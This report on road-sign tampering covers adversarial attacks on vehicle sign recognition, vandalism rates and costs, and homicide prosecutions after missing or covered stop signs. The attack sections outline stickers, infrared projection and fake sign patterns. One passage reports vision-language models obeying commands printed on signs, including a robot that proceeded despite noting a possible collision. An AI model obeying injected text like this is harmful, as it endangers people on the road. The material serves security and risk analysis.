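# Tampering with road signs and signals, and what it says about attacks on machine vision

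## Road signs, machine vision and the question of how often anyone attacks

Highway authorities use road signs and traffic signals to instruct, warn and direct people on the road. Some signs, such as stop signs and speed limits, are legally binding. Others warn of a bend or a school crossing, or show the way. Traffic signals make conflicting streams of vehicles take turns. All of them depend on trust between drivers. Someone on a main road goes through a junction without slowing because they expect the driver on the side road to have a stop sign and obey it. If a thief has taken the sign, they will be wrong.

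People steal road signs, shoot them, paint them, cover them, and break into electronic message boards. Many cars now have cameras and software that read signs. In most of these cars the software assists a human driver, for instance by showing the speed limit on the dashboard, but in a driverless car it helps decide when to brake. Security researchers have shown that a few stickers can make such software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The long record of ordinary tampering with signs is one of the few sources of evidence on whether, and how often, people outside research groups will try this.

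Tampering means any deliberate, unauthorised removal, damage, covering, alteration or reprogramming of a road sign or signal, whatever the motive. It includes a student unbolting a stop sign for a bedroom wall, but not a lorry driver backing into the post by mistake. An adversarial alteration is a change designed to make a machine misread an object, often while people still read it correctly, such as stickers that leave the word STOP legible but lead the software to report a 45 mph limit.

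Incidence is the number of new cases per year. If vandals damage 4 of a town's 100 signs in a year, the incidence is 4 per 100 signs per year. Prevalence is the share of signs that are tampered with at a given moment. If an inspector checks the same 100 signs one morning and finds one damaged, the prevalence is 1%. In a steady state, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the average time a sign stays damaged, so 4 new cases a year lasting three months each leave about 1 sign in 100 damaged on any given day.

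The base rate of attack is how often attacks happen in a given population over a given period. An example is the yearly number of adversarial alterations per 100,000 stop signs in one US state. An engineer would want that number before deciding whether odd marks on one sign are an attack or just graffiti.

### How a vehicle reads a sign

Machine perception covers the cameras, sensors and software that a vehicle or roadside device uses to detect and read its surroundings. A camera supplies a stream of still images, or frames. A detector finds the part of a frame that contains a sign, and a classifier decides which sign it is. Both are usually neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of labelled examples. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. A single-stage system detects and classifies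 in one step, which is efficient but works less well as the number of sign types grows. A two-stage system first finds anything that looks like a sign, then classifies each candidate separately.

The software processes many images of each sign as the car approaches. *AdROD* (2026), a study of defences against altered signs, uses a simulation in which the loop from camera image to driving command runs 20 times a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 centimetres between frames. At 100 km/h, it captures half as many frames over the same approach. An alteration that works in one photograph may therefore have no effect on a moving car, because correct readings from the frames before and after can outweigh the error.

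A digital map can serve as a second source for the speed limit. After researchers at the security company McAfee fooled a car with an altered speed limit sign, Fortune (2020) reported that manufacturers were already building in map data with the correct limits. But maps have gaps, and Zimmer and colleagues point to new roads, indoor sites and construction zones. They also expect, though they did not measure it, that a car whose camera detects a limit of 20 km/h where the map gives 80 would probably brake anyway. If they are right, a map protects better against a falsely high limit than against a falsely low one.

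People and software also rely on different features of a sign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, generated images of stop signs with one feature missing at a time. When the lettering was missing, human viewers recognised a stop sign in 19% of the images and the software did in 82%. The researchers had built these images to deceive software, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary road signs, but an attacker could exploit it.

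### From stickers on a stop sign to production cars

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017, revised 2018) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers wrote a program that searched for a pattern of stickers that was small, used colours a printer could reproduce, and pushed the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer across many photographs taken at different distances and angles. A mask confined the pattern to shapes resembling graffiti, on the theory that people expect graffiti on signs and ignore it.

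The classifier output "Speed Limit 45" for a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it in every stationary test image, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. It gave the same output in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video shot by a smartphone mounted on a car travelling at up to 20 mph. When the stickers spelled out LOVE and HATE, it gave that output in about 67% of the stationary images.

These figures describe a favourable case for the attacker. The researchers had built the classifier and had full access to its workings. They also cropped each image by hand, so the software never had to find the sign. When they cropped the images semi-randomly, the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer less often, 70% of the time on average. Fortune (2017) noted that the demonstration used no commercial driving system. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*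 (2017) appeared in reply within months, and its title states its result. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) still described this as the latest result in the exchange, but Eykholt and colleagues had by then reported that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first reported successful attack on a commercial sign reader. The attack used altered speed limit signs under real driving conditions and did not require access to the system's internals. McAfee's 2020 demonstration worked only when the researchers repeated a particular sequence of switching on a driver-assistance function and encountering the altered sign. Mobileye, a supplier of such systems, replied that the alteration could also fool a human driver.

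UC Irvine (2025) announced that its researchers had used multicoloured stickers to make sign recognition systems miss real signs or report signs that did not exist, and stressed how cheap and easy this was. However, attacks from earlier research succeeded much less often than expected across the commercial systems in the study. A design feature the researchers call spatial memorisation probably explains all or much of this. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the result for a while even if the camera then loses the sign. With this feature, stickers meant to hide a stop sign must work during the whole approach, since one correct reading is enough to defeat them. Making the car report a false sign is easier because it takes only one wrong reading.

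That asymmetry may help explain the much higher figure Ma and colleagues obtained later in 2025. They printed patterns resembling street art or advertising, without altering any signs, and drove cars of two production brands past them. They ran each scenario ten times, moving the car away after every run so that its memory would clear. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign that was not there. Of 121 people who looked at the images, 21% thought they saw a real sign.

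The 97% figure covers only what appeared on a screen, and nobody reported that the cars braked. The evidence for braking comes from a simulation, in which the vehicle stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs but never for patterns made with older methods. The new pattern did better mainly because it could be recognised from farther away. In physical tests, detection software recognised it from as far as 30 metres and an older pattern from only about 15, which leaves roughly one second at 50 km/h. Two brands and two types of sign are also weak evidence about cars in general.

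Research published in 2026 has moved towards attacks that people cannot see. Zimmer and colleagues shone an infrared flashlight through a printed transparent film to project a pattern onto a sign. Many car cameras register infrared light. The equipment costs less than $50, fits behind a bush and takes tens of seconds to set up. Success rates reached 100% in some conditions, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h, though the method assumes a camera without an infrared filter. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a 30-centimetre infrared display placed in front of real signs, which an operator can switch on for one chosen vehicle and then off again. With the display in place, research classifiers often misclassified a stop sign as "No Vehicles".

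The old sticker method also still works to some extent. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary classifiers, each given photographs from four distances, classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 12 of 16 for versions trained to resist such attacks. But all the photographs were taken from under five metres away, far closer than the distance at which a car at speed has to respond to a sign.

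A newer weakness is that vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, can follow commands printed on signs. Some researchers have tested these models as drivers. In *CHAI* (2025), GPT-4o advised stopping at a real stop sign, then advised turning left after the researchers added a sign with printed text nearby. The Drive (2026) reported that such commands succeeded 81.8% of the time in simulated driving. It also described a small robotic vehicle in a hallway that obeyed "Proceed Onward" even though its output mentioned a possible collision. Neither test involved a production car.

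Several of these methods leave the real sign untouched, so they are not tampering as defined above. A highway agency that logs damaged signs would not record a poster on a wall or a lamp in a hedge.

### A possible attack and an actual one

Every percentage above is a share of researchers' attempts, in which a skilled person altered a sign and a suitable camera viewed it. The base rate of attack is the number of attacks per sign per year, which laboratory tests can't measure, however many succeed. A crude method that works one time in fifty could cause several crashes if thousands of people used it, which is more than a method that works 97% of the time would cause if nobody used it.

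The people who build these attacks sometimes distinguish between whether an attack works and whether anyone is likely to use it. Steve Povolny of McAfee, speaking about the altered speed limit sign, told Fortune it was "quite improbable that we'll ever see this in the wild" before truly autonomous vehicles arrived. He was predicting attackers' interest, and his own success in fooling the car was not evidence either way. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in a number of cities, so his forecast no longer offers much reassurance.

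### From tampering to a crash

Even a real attack is some distance from an injury. Someone tampers with a sign; the sign stays in that state for a time; a vehicle meets it; the driver or the machine misreads it; and a crash does or does not follow. The expected number of crashes is the product of the quantities along the way:

crashes per year = tampered signs per year × days until repair × vehicles per day × chance of a misreading × chance of a crash after a misreading

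Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stolen stop sign is missing for two days on a side road with 500 vehicles a day, one driver in ten fails to stop, and one in a thousand of those failures ends in a collision. That gives 1,000 approaches, 100 missed stops and an expected 0.1 crashes, or one crash for every ten signs stolen. If someone puts stickers on the sign instead of stealing it, and only 5 of the 500 daily vehicles have software that the stickers can fool, only 10 approaches are at risk over the two days. Even if all 10 vehicles fail to stop, the expected number of crashes is 0.01.

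The last two factors depend heavily on whether a person is driving. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that a human driver may notice stickers or strange lighting on a sign and take over. If the attack uses an infrared pattern, the driver sees an ordinary stop sign but can still notice that the car is not slowing down. A driverless car has no driver to notice the problem and take over.

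Misreadings also vary in severity. *AdROD* sorts its simulated approaches to an altered stop sign into safe stops, marginal stops on or slightly beyond the line, and missed stops. The defence is weaker at high speed because the car collects fewer frames of the sign, and one of the two versions tested then struggles to track the sign for long enough to activate. The danger also depends on the type of error. A missed stop sends a car into crossing traffic, whereas a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, the case that worries Ma and colleagues, risks a rear-end collision.

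Past tampering with road signs and signals might be evidence about attacks on machine vision, because both require someone to decide to interfere with what road users see, usually at an unguarded roadside and with little chance of being caught. If people have tampered at a measurable rate for decades, that rate and the share of cases meant to cause harm give a first estimate of how many people would try to deceive a camera.

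## How often signs are stolen, shot, painted or knocked down

Calculating a tampering rate requires knowing how many signs people damaged or took in a given period and how many were standing to begin with. Few highway agencies have had both numbers. The Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Countermeasures for Sign Vandalism* (1986), a guide for state and local road staff, found that many agencies kept no inventory of their signs and no record of vandalism, and warned readers not to take the resulting figures as proven. Most estimates are therefore based on repair jobs or budgets. The better-documented counts all come from the United States between 1978 and 2006, so they cover tampering with signs that only humans read.

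### Five counties in Iowa

*Engineering Study for Reducing Sign Vandalism* (Harris, 1992), the final report of a ten-year project at the Iowa Department of Transportation, gives the most detailed breakdown. Five counties recorded each incident from autumn 1983 to 1987. The total was 3,653, or roughly 850 to 1,100 a year depending on when in 1987 the recording stopped. Stop signs accounted for 710 of these, about one in five, followed by curve warnings with 437 and "stop ahead" signs with 408. Yield signs accounted for only 11.

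The sign or post was broken in 38% of cases, and the sign was stolen in 34%. Gunfire accounted for 11%, posts pulled out of the ground for 6%, paint for 2%, bending for 1% and "other" for the remaining 8%.

The large "broken" category probably includes accidents, which do not count as tampering, and the Iowa records do not separate them from deliberate damage. In a 1990 survey, over 70% of the Iowa counties that replied said that vehicles running over posts or pulling them out did the most damage. Harris suspected young people in four-wheel drives, but a few counties also mentioned large farm equipment. Even if every broken sign were an accident, more than half of the incidents would remain, most of them thefts.

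Pottawattamie County logged as many as 557 incidents in a year and Lucas County 239, while none of the other three counties passed 80. In Lucas County, incidents rose in summer, when schools were closed. Shooting followed the hunting season. About 52% of the signs that were shot were hit in the four months from October through January.

Harris found that each road surface's share of the vandalism was close to its share of the mileage. Dirt roads, for example, had 8% of the incidents and 7% of the miles. The Traffic and Safety Informational Series' *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019), an Iowa fact sheet, reports that about 80% of vandalised signs are on roads with little traffic. That figure is probably Harris's, since 80% of his incidents with a recorded road surface happened on gravel or dirt. Most county roads in Iowa are gravel or dirt, so the 80% does not show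 that vandals prefer quiet roads. They may still hit a larger share of the signs there, if unpaved roads have fewer signs per mile.

The Iowa study can't give a rate, because Harris did not report how many signs the five counties had. He recommended, among other things, that agencies set up an inventory.

### Night inspections in North Carolina

*Field Investigation of Highway Sign Damage Rates and Inspector Accuracy*, by Immaneni, Rasdorf and colleagues, counted the total number of signs as well as the damaged ones. Between January and April 2005, the researchers rode along with state sign crews in five of North Carolina's 14 highway divisions. Two inspectors drove a pickup truck slowly along a road at night, looked at each sign in the headlights, and rejected any that were too dull or damaged to work.

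The crews inspected 1,681 signs. They rejected 78 (about 4.6%) for man-made damage, 60 for natural damage such as tree sap, and 134 because they reflected too little light. Some signs failed on more than one count. The 4.6% is the share of signs with disqualifying man-made damage at the time of inspection, not the rate at which signs are damaged.

The researchers report that 2.37% of signs are damaged each year, by people or by nature. Damage by people alone affects 1.3% of signs, and another 0.17% have both kinds of damage, so people damage about 1.5% of signs a year. The yearly rate at first looks like a mistake, because the relevant table lists 40 damaged signs out of 1,681, or 2.38%, as if the researchers had taken a snapshot and labelled it a yearly rate.

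The table suggests otherwise. For one division it lists 7 damaged signs out of 344 and a rate of 2.13%, but 2.13% of 344 is 7.33 signs. Crews in that division had rejected 22 signs for damage, 17 of them for man-made damage and 5 for natural damage, and a third of 22 is 7.33. Immaneni and colleagues assumed that crews inspect interstates every year, other primary roads every two years and secondary roads every three. They seem to have divided the raw counts by those intervals and rounded the results to whole signs. If so, the 1.5% is an estimate of incidence, and the 4.6% is the corresponding prevalence.

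Dividing by years gives the right rate only if all the damage happened after the previous inspection. *Designing an Efficient Nighttime Sign Inspection Procedure to Ensure Motorist Safety* (Rasdorf, Hummer and colleagues, 2006) reports that 77 of 177 rejected signs, or 44%, were still in place a year later. Some damaged signs may therefore remain from one inspection to the next and be counted twice, which would make the yearly rate too high. Crews treated some signs as more urgent, replacing 12 of the 15 rejected signs in the top priority class, which includes stop and yield signs, but only 62% of the rejected warning signs and 38% of the rest.

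The timing of the inspections, by contrast, lowered the measured rate. North Carolina crews replace most mower-damaged signs in the autumn, most gunshot signs in early winter, and knocked-down signs when they find them, so much of this damage was gone before the researchers arrived. The rate also does not fully account for theft. Among the vandalised signs that remained, paintballs had damaged about 66%, gunshots 26% and eggs 8%. Theft made up a third of the Iowa incidents but is missing from this list, almost certainly because of how the researchers collected the data and not because of a difference between the two states.

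To fill the gap, the researchers divided the spending on sign replacement in the state's accounts by the average cost of a sign. They arrived at 67,000 signs replaced in 2005, about 7% of the 970,000 signs the state owned. By their estimate, crews replaced 2.9% of all signs each year outside the inspection process, two thirds of them (about 1.9% of all signs) because of damage caused by people. Adding the 1.5% from the inspections gives about 3.4% a year. Rasdorf and colleagues put vandalism outside the inspections at 2.4%, which would make the total about 3.9%.

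Three to four signs in a hundred per year is probably the best available figure for a whole state. For deliberate damage, it is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate, because Immaneni and colleagues also count mowers and collisions as human causes. It also covers only damage bad enough for someone to replace the sign. Most crews would replace a stop sign with any noticeable mark, but for other signs the test was whether the damage obscured the message, so a speed limit sign with a few small stickers could pass inspection and go uncounted.

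Damage rates also varied widely between divisions. The combined yearly rate for human and natural damage was 5.66% in one division and zero in a coastal one. The researchers suggested that the coastal crews replaced damaged signs sooner.

### Where "one sign in ten" comes from

Two older counts gave somewhat higher rates. In 1978 the US Forest Service, which was responsible for 396,000 road and campground signs, found that vandals had damaged about 24,000, or 6%, beyond repair. The Federal Highway Administration manual treats this as a yearly rate. Both numbers come from the same agency, which is a strength. But these signs stood in forests and campgrounds, where hunters have guns and, the Forest Service noted, campers burn wooden signposts.

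Washtenaw County in Michigan had more than 20,000 signs but kept no records of vandalism, so its road commission went through three months of work reports. From June to August 1980, vandalism was the reason for 147 of 502 sign jobs, or 29%. The county applied that share to the 3,621 signs it repaired or replaced in 1981 and estimated that vandals had damaged 1,050, about 5% of all its signs. The manual's compiler pointed out that the summer share may be too high, since vandalism tends to rise in summer.

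None of these counts reaches 10%, but people usually say that vandals damage one sign in ten every year. The manual gives this figure twice, first as one sign in ten that "is vandalized" each year and, some twenty pages later, as one in ten that "must be replaced" because of vandalism. The second claim is stronger, since a crew can often clean or patch a damaged sign. Both references are to unpublished, undated information from the Federal Highway Administration, which also published the manual. Nobody outside the agency can check a sample, survey or calculation behind the number.

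People have kept repeating the estimate anyway. The 2019 Iowa fact sheet applies it to Iowa alone and introduces it with "it is believed". A shorter version in the same Traffic and Safety Informational Series omits those words and states the estimate as a fact about Iowa. Harris's final report on the Iowa project gives no such rate.

Some agencies independently reported figures near 10%. Anchorage told federal officials that vandals hit 10% of its signs annually, and a few state agencies gave similar answers around 1980. The manual's compiler could not always tell whether these figures came from records or were a "best guess". They may be right for particular places, and lightly damaged signs could raise the true rate well above the replacement rate. But as a national average, 10% is much less well supported than the 3% to 6% from the agencies that counted.

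Another popular figure, about 30%, is vandalism's share of the signs that an agency replaces, not of all the signs it owns. In a 1981 survey by the National Safety Council, an American safety charity, vandalism accounted for 28% of sign replacements on average, with states ranging from under 10% to over 70%. In Florida, according to the Transportation Research Board's undated article *Replacing Vandalized Road Signs Costs Florida $335,000 Annually*, some 29,000 signs a year were replaced because of vandalism, a third of the 88,000 that the state's sign shop made. North Carolina replaced about 7% of its signs in 2005, and Washtenaw County repaired or replaced up to 18% in 1981. If vandalism caused 30% of that work, it affected about 2% of signs in North Carolina and up to about 5% in Washtenaw.

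### What it costs

National cost estimates differ even more than the rates.

| Estimated US cost per year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| About $50 million | Federal Highway Administration estimate of direct costs to states, counties and cities, early 1980s |
| About $414 million | Traffic and Safety Informational Series, 2019, with no source |
| Nearly $1 billion | Calculation in the Federal Highway Administration manual, 1986 |
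| Nearly $2 billion | Unpublished, undated information from a company called The Tufnut Works, repeated in the manual |

Chadda and Carter (1984) estimated in *Sign Vandalism* that the indirect costs, meaning injuries and legal claims, were in the same range as the $50 million. Including them would only roughly double the lowest estimate, so they do not explain a fortyfold spread.

The manual's compiler calculated the $1 billion from the roughly $10.6 billion a year that American governments spent on road maintenance, assuming that on average 30% of this went on signs and that vandalism caused 30% of the sign costs. The 30% share for signs looks too high, at least for the states. In an earlier survey, 29 of the 38 state agencies that reported this share spent less than 20% of their maintenance budget on signs.

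The $2 billion appears to come from the one-in-ten figure. The Tufnut Works also supplied an estimate that the country had 250 million signs worth $75 each, or nearly $19 billion in total. A tenth of that is nearly $2 billion, though the manual does not show this calculation. The company had a commercial interest in sign theft, since the manual lists a "Tufnut" among the special fasteners that make signs harder to steal.

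The figure of 250 million signs is also doubtful. The country has 4 million miles of road, so it would mean more than 60 signs a mile. North Carolina had about 12 a mile on its state roads. City streets have more signs than country roads, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

The lowest estimate, $50 million, looks too low. If vandals damaged a tenth of 250 million signs, it would allow only $2 for each repair. Washtenaw County estimated $112.50 per vandalised sign, including the post and the crew's time. Florida's figure works out at about $12 a sign, partly because its sign shop reclaimed two thirds of the damaged signs it got back. The Forest Service's 1978 losses come to about $58 a sign for the damage itself, or $135 with labour, travel and materials. Estimates can therefore differ tenfold depending on whether they cover only the aluminium sheet or the whole job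 of installing a new sign.

A rough calculation from the better counts gives a figure somewhere in between. The country would have around 50 million signs at North Carolina's density. If people damage 3% to 4% of them a year, and each costs what it cost Washtenaw County, the annual cost would be about $170 million to $225 million at early 1980s prices. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, and the number of signs on city streets could raise it a good deal.

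Go! Magazine's *Taking the laughs out of sign vandalism* (2014) still used the $50 million figure thirty years later, without adjusting it for inflation. It also says that theft and damage are rising, as Chadda and Carter had said in 1984. The counts do not support this claim. Wisconsin's numbers fell sharply in the 1970s, Harris saw no clear improvement in Iowa, and no agency mentioned here published a series long enough to show a national trend.

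### Who does it, and why

Most of what researchers know about the people who steal or damage signs comes from student surveys. In 1985 a team at Iowa State University questioned 506 students for the Iowa project. The table shows the percentage who answered yes.

| Have you ever… | Male (207) | Female (299) | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| been in a group that took a sign? | 27 | 14 | 20 |
| been in a group that painted on a sign? | 5 | 5 | 5 |
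| been in a group that shot at a sign? | 26 | 4 | 14 |
| personally taken a sign? | 17 | 7 | 14 |
| personally painted on a sign? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| shot at a sign? | 22 | 3 | 10 |
| run down a highway sign? | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The printed total of 14% for people who had personally taken a sign is wrong. If 17% of 207 men and 7% of 299 women had done so, that is about 56 people, or 11% of the sample, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The 14% may be a copying error from the line above, and 11% is the safer figure.

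The survey shows that sign theft was fairly common among Iowa students, even at 11%. But it asked whether they had *ever* stolen a sign, so the answers don't give a yearly rate, and several students could answer yes to the question about groups because of the same stolen sign. Some students may also have boasted or kept quiet. Painting on signs was much rarer than taking them or shooting at them, which is consistent with the 2% of incidents that the Iowa counties attributed to paint.

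In the spring of 1992 the university's researchers telephoned a random sample of 194 college students, and 22% of the men and 5% of the women said they had been involved in stealing a traffic sign. Harris concluded that behaviour had not changed appreciably since 1985. That is reasonable for the men, but the women's figure had dropped from 14% to 5%, if the earlier question about groups is the right comparison. However, the wording was different and the sample was small.

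The most common reason for taking signs in the 1992 survey, given by 36% of the men and 50% of the women, was that they liked the sign's message and wanted it in their room. About a quarter mentioned peer pressure.

Police data from Wisconsin point to the same age group. Of the people caught for vandalism, 94% were male and 92% were 19 or younger. However, these figures cover all kinds of vandalism and include only the people police caught. They probably overstate the male share of sign thieves, since women made up over a third of the students in the 1985 survey who admitted taking a sign.

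The signs thieves choose are further evidence of their motives. The Federal Highway Administration manual mentions thefts of street signs with a person's name on them, signs that match a film or a band, and signs with unusual wording. Go! Magazine adds High Street, for its association with marijuana, and streets that share a name with a Beatles song. Florida once marked the mileposts on Alligator Alley, a highway across the south of the state, with a picture of a hitch-hiking alligator in six bright colours. People stole so many that the state switched to plain black and white.

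Some thieves sell the aluminium for scrap rather than keep the sign as a souvenir. Some people shoot at signs for target practice or, Go! Magazine suggests, as a gesture against authority. Others tear signs down because they don't want to obey them. In election years, people also put political stickers on signs.

Motives vary somewhat by place. The manual links gunfire with rural roads and hunting areas, theft with areas around colleges, and paint, stickers and graffiti with towns, especially near schools. State agencies therefore reported very different main problems. One attributed 52% of its vandalism to gunshots and 9% to theft, while another attributed 21% to gunshots, 29% to theft and the remaining half to defacement. So a count from rural Iowa is a poor guide to sign vandalism in a city centre.

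Harris does not list wanting to cause a crash among the reasons, and the manual does not list it among the motives for theft. This is some evidence that the motive is rare, though hardly anyone would admit it to a telephone interviewer. People have still died, because a missing stop sign is just as dangerous when the thief only wanted a decoration.

The nearest traditional equivalent of an adversarial alteration is changing a sign's message for human readers. Go! Magazine mentions altered speed limits, and the manual lists wording changed with crayon, lipstick or ink markers, but none of the counts has a separate category for such changes. In Iowa they would fall under the 2% "painted" or the 8% "other", and in North Carolina the three recorded types were paintballs, gunshots and eggs. Changed messages are probably a small part of sign vandalism, but nobody has measured their share.

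### Campaigns and stronger bolts

Wisconsin's transport department recorded 8,556 cases of vandalism on the state highways in 1975. In 1976 the state ran a prevention campaign that included an education programme, a stricter law and a month-long amnesty, during which people handed back 2,500 signs, some dating from the 1930s. Recorded cases fell 57% that year, to 3,661, and averaged 2,738 a year from 1977 to 1982.

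The fall is too large and lasting to dismiss easily, but the campaign may not have caused all of it. According to Harris, Wisconsin acted after a rash of incidents, so 1975 may have been an unusually bad year. If it was, some of the fall would have happened anyway. We can't check this because the published figures don't include earlier years, and there was no comparison state. The law, the lessons and the amnesty were also introduced together, so their effects can't be separated.

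Iowa copied the approach, sending posters, brochures and bumper stickers to more than 200 school districts from 1987 to 1990. Vandalism had cost the counties over $1 million a year a decade earlier, and in a 1990 survey the figure was more than $1.5 million. Harris concluded that the campaign had evidently not reduced the cost appreciably.

This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. The five counties' incident records end in 1987, the year the school campaign began, so Harris could judge the results only by costs. Rising prices could have hidden a modest fall in the number of signs damaged, though a fall as large as Wisconsin's would have been much harder to hide. Iowa's stricter law also came only after the school campaign, whereas Wisconsin introduced all its measures at once.

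Iowa later had a small success with an amnesty. After prosecutors charged an organisation that had about 40 road signs, the county attorney's office held an amnesty week, and people returned over 100 signs, barricades and other devices. Wentz (2000) described how a trade association, with support from the Federal Highway Administration, launched a national education campaign around a video called "Danger Signs".

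Agencies have also tried to make signs harder to damage. They mount signs higher and further from the road and fasten them with bolts that need special tools. Where people shoot at signs, they use plywood, because a bullet leaves a neat hole in plywood but dents and chips a much wider area of aluminium. El Monte, California, covered its stop signs with a transparent film. Vandals wrote graffiti on 12 of 300 signs, and workers wiped it off with solvent.

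The manual's compiler admitted that most of the claims for these methods rest on the impressions of the people who used them. Virginia and Washtenaw County put warning stickers on the backs of their signs, and staff in both places believed that vandalism had gone down, but neither had figures to show it. Some local agencies in Michigan reported a cheaper remedy for the theft of street signs with people's names on them, which was to add "St." or "Ave." after the name.

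## Missing and covered stop signs: fatal crashes and prosecutions

Most tampering with road signs hurts nobody, but when a stop sign is missing, a driver can go straight into crossing traffic. After two such crashes, one in Florida and one in Ohio, prosecutors brought homicide charges against young people. The Florida case is much better known, but the evidence of tampering there is far weaker.

### Three deaths in Florida

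Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, Kevin Farr was driving south on Keysville Road, in the countryside east of Tampa, with his friends Brian Hernandez and Randall White. All three were 18. At the junction with Lithia-Pinecrest Road, a phosphate lorry that had the right of way hit their car from the side and killed them all. Investigators found the stop sign for Keysville Road on the ground nearby.

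Rumours that local young people had been stealing signs led police to Thomas Miller, Christopher Cole and Nissa Baillie, who shared a mobile home less than three miles away. The three, all aged 19 or 20, admitted taking about 20 signs, most of which they had thrown off a bridge into a creek after the crash. According to an investigator, Cole said they did this so that nobody would think they had taken down the stop sign at the junction. All three denied touching that sign. Davison (1997), in *Youths get 15 years for fatal theft of signs*, reported that they had admitted stealing 19 stop signs, but only one of the 21 recovered signs that prosecutors produced at the trial was a stop sign.

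In April 1996 prosecutors charged each of them with three counts of manslaughter and one of grand theft. The Florida District Court of Appeal's *Miller v. State* (2001) sets out the evidence, which was all circumstantial. The signs the defendants admitted taking had stood within five miles of the crash. When a car interrupted them, they had sometimes left a sign on the ground to collect later. The fallen stop sign was missing its top bolt, and a warning sign a tenth of a mile up the road was missing one bolt and had the other partly unscrewed. The prosecution argued that the three had started to steal the stop sign and then abandoned it. But the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* reported that there were no fingerprints on the sign and no eyewitnesses.

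The prosecution's case was weakest on when the stop sign was taken. The defendants said they had taken all the signs on one Friday evening, which Cole put at least five days before the crash. A prosecution witness had seen the signs at their home a couple of days before the crash. Yet according to the trial testimony, the stop sign was still standing the day before the crash. Only Larry Jarrard, a friend of the defendants, placed the thefts that late. He was not sure when they had taken the signs, but answered, "I believe they said the day before."

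On 14 May 1997 the jury convicted all three on every count. During jury selection, half the pool had said they had taken a road sign, and three of them sat on the six-member jury. In June the judge sentenced each defendant to 30 years in prison with 15 suspended. Under Florida's rules, they would have had to serve nearly 13 years. The judge told Cole that he did not believe the three had meant to cause anyone's death, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Vandals Get 15 Years For Fatal Prank*. One juror asked him for leniency because the jury had not known how long the sentences could be. White's mother sided with the defendants, saying she was convinced they had not removed the sign. All three were free on bail during their appeal.

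The jury had also heard evidence that a lorry might have knocked the sign down by accident. A man driving to lunch the day before the crash saw a lorry reversing across the road towards the sign, and when he came back the sign was on the ground. An engineer testified for the defence that a sideways force had struck the sign, while the prosecution's expert thought that someone had pulled it out of the ground.

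According to the National Registry of Exonerations, more witnesses came forward at a hearing in 1998. They said the sign had been down for days before the crash, and some said they had told detectives and prosecutors, who disregarded them. Their account contradicts the prosecution's theory that the sign was stolen the night before, but it also means a lorry could not have knocked it down the previous lunchtime, which hurts the defence. An earlier fall would also narrow the gap between the sign coming down and the Friday when the defendants said they were out stealing signs, and that gap had been their best argument. The earlier and later witnesses can't all be right, and no jury heard the later ones.

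Jarrard had withdrawn his testimony before the sentencing. He told the court that he had lied about the date because the prosecutor threatened him, and that he feared being charged with destroying evidence because he had helped dump the signs. The prosecutor denied threatening him, and the judge refused a new trial.

On 28 February 2001 (the registry says March), the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed Miller's manslaughter convictions on narrower grounds, because of errors in the prosecutor's closing argument. She had twice told the jury that Jarrard was "relatively certain" of the date. She had also invited the jurors to watch Miller's eyes on a video of his police interview, treating an officer's remarks about body language as expert evidence. The defence had not objected to either point at the time, so the court could reverse only if the jury could not have reached its verdict without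 these errors. The court found that it could not have, in what it called an "extremely close case".

Two of the three judges thought Jarrard's answer was just enough evidence to put the case before a jury. The third agreed with the reversal but thought the trial judge should have acquitted the defendants of manslaughter. The court reversed the other two defendants' manslaughter convictions on the same grounds in *Cole v. State* (2001) and *Baillie v. State* (2001).

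On 21 May 2001 prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges rather than retry the three defendants. The court dismissed the theft convictions after the three completed community service.

Nobody has established why the sign was down. The loosened bolts suggest that someone had tampered with signs on that road, but they do not show who did it or when. A lorry may also have hit a sign that a thief had already loosened. The three deaths therefore count as possible rather than proven deaths from tampering.

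Many people still present the case as proven. The trial was on national television, and an Iowa county engineer planned to build a national education campaign around it. In 2014, thirteen years after the reversal, Go! Magazine opened its article on sign vandalism with the three deaths, the convictions and the prison sentences, and did not mention the appeal. It also stated as fact that the defendants had taken the signs hours before the crash, which the prosecution had struggled to prove. The case is the best-known example of deadly tampering, but the state gave up trying to prove that the defendants had tampered with the sign involved in the crash.

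At least 11 trial witnesses had noticed the fallen sign in the day before the crash, but none had reported it. Many drivers evidently passed through the junction safely while the sign was down. The risk to each vehicle was small, but nobody put the sign back, so the risk remained when Farr arrived in the dark.

### Plastic wrap and petroleum jelly in Ohio

On 17 August 2011 Jeanne Shea, 81, drove past a stop sign in Pickaway County, Ohio, and collided with a vehicle on the crossing road. Somebody had covered the sign with several layers of plastic wrap and petroleum jelly. Shea's sister Mary Spangler, 85, died that day, and Shea died on 6 September. Early accounts mention only one death because Shea was still in hospital when Claims Journal reported the first charges.

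Police charged Seth Stonerock, 19, and Derek Greenlee, 18, with involuntary manslaughter. Stonerock admitted wrapping the sign while Greenlee waited in their vehicle. Greenlee had told him the prank was "not a good idea" but did nothing to stop it, according to the local law director quoted by Fox News (2014). A judge dismissed the charge against Greenlee for lack of evidence.

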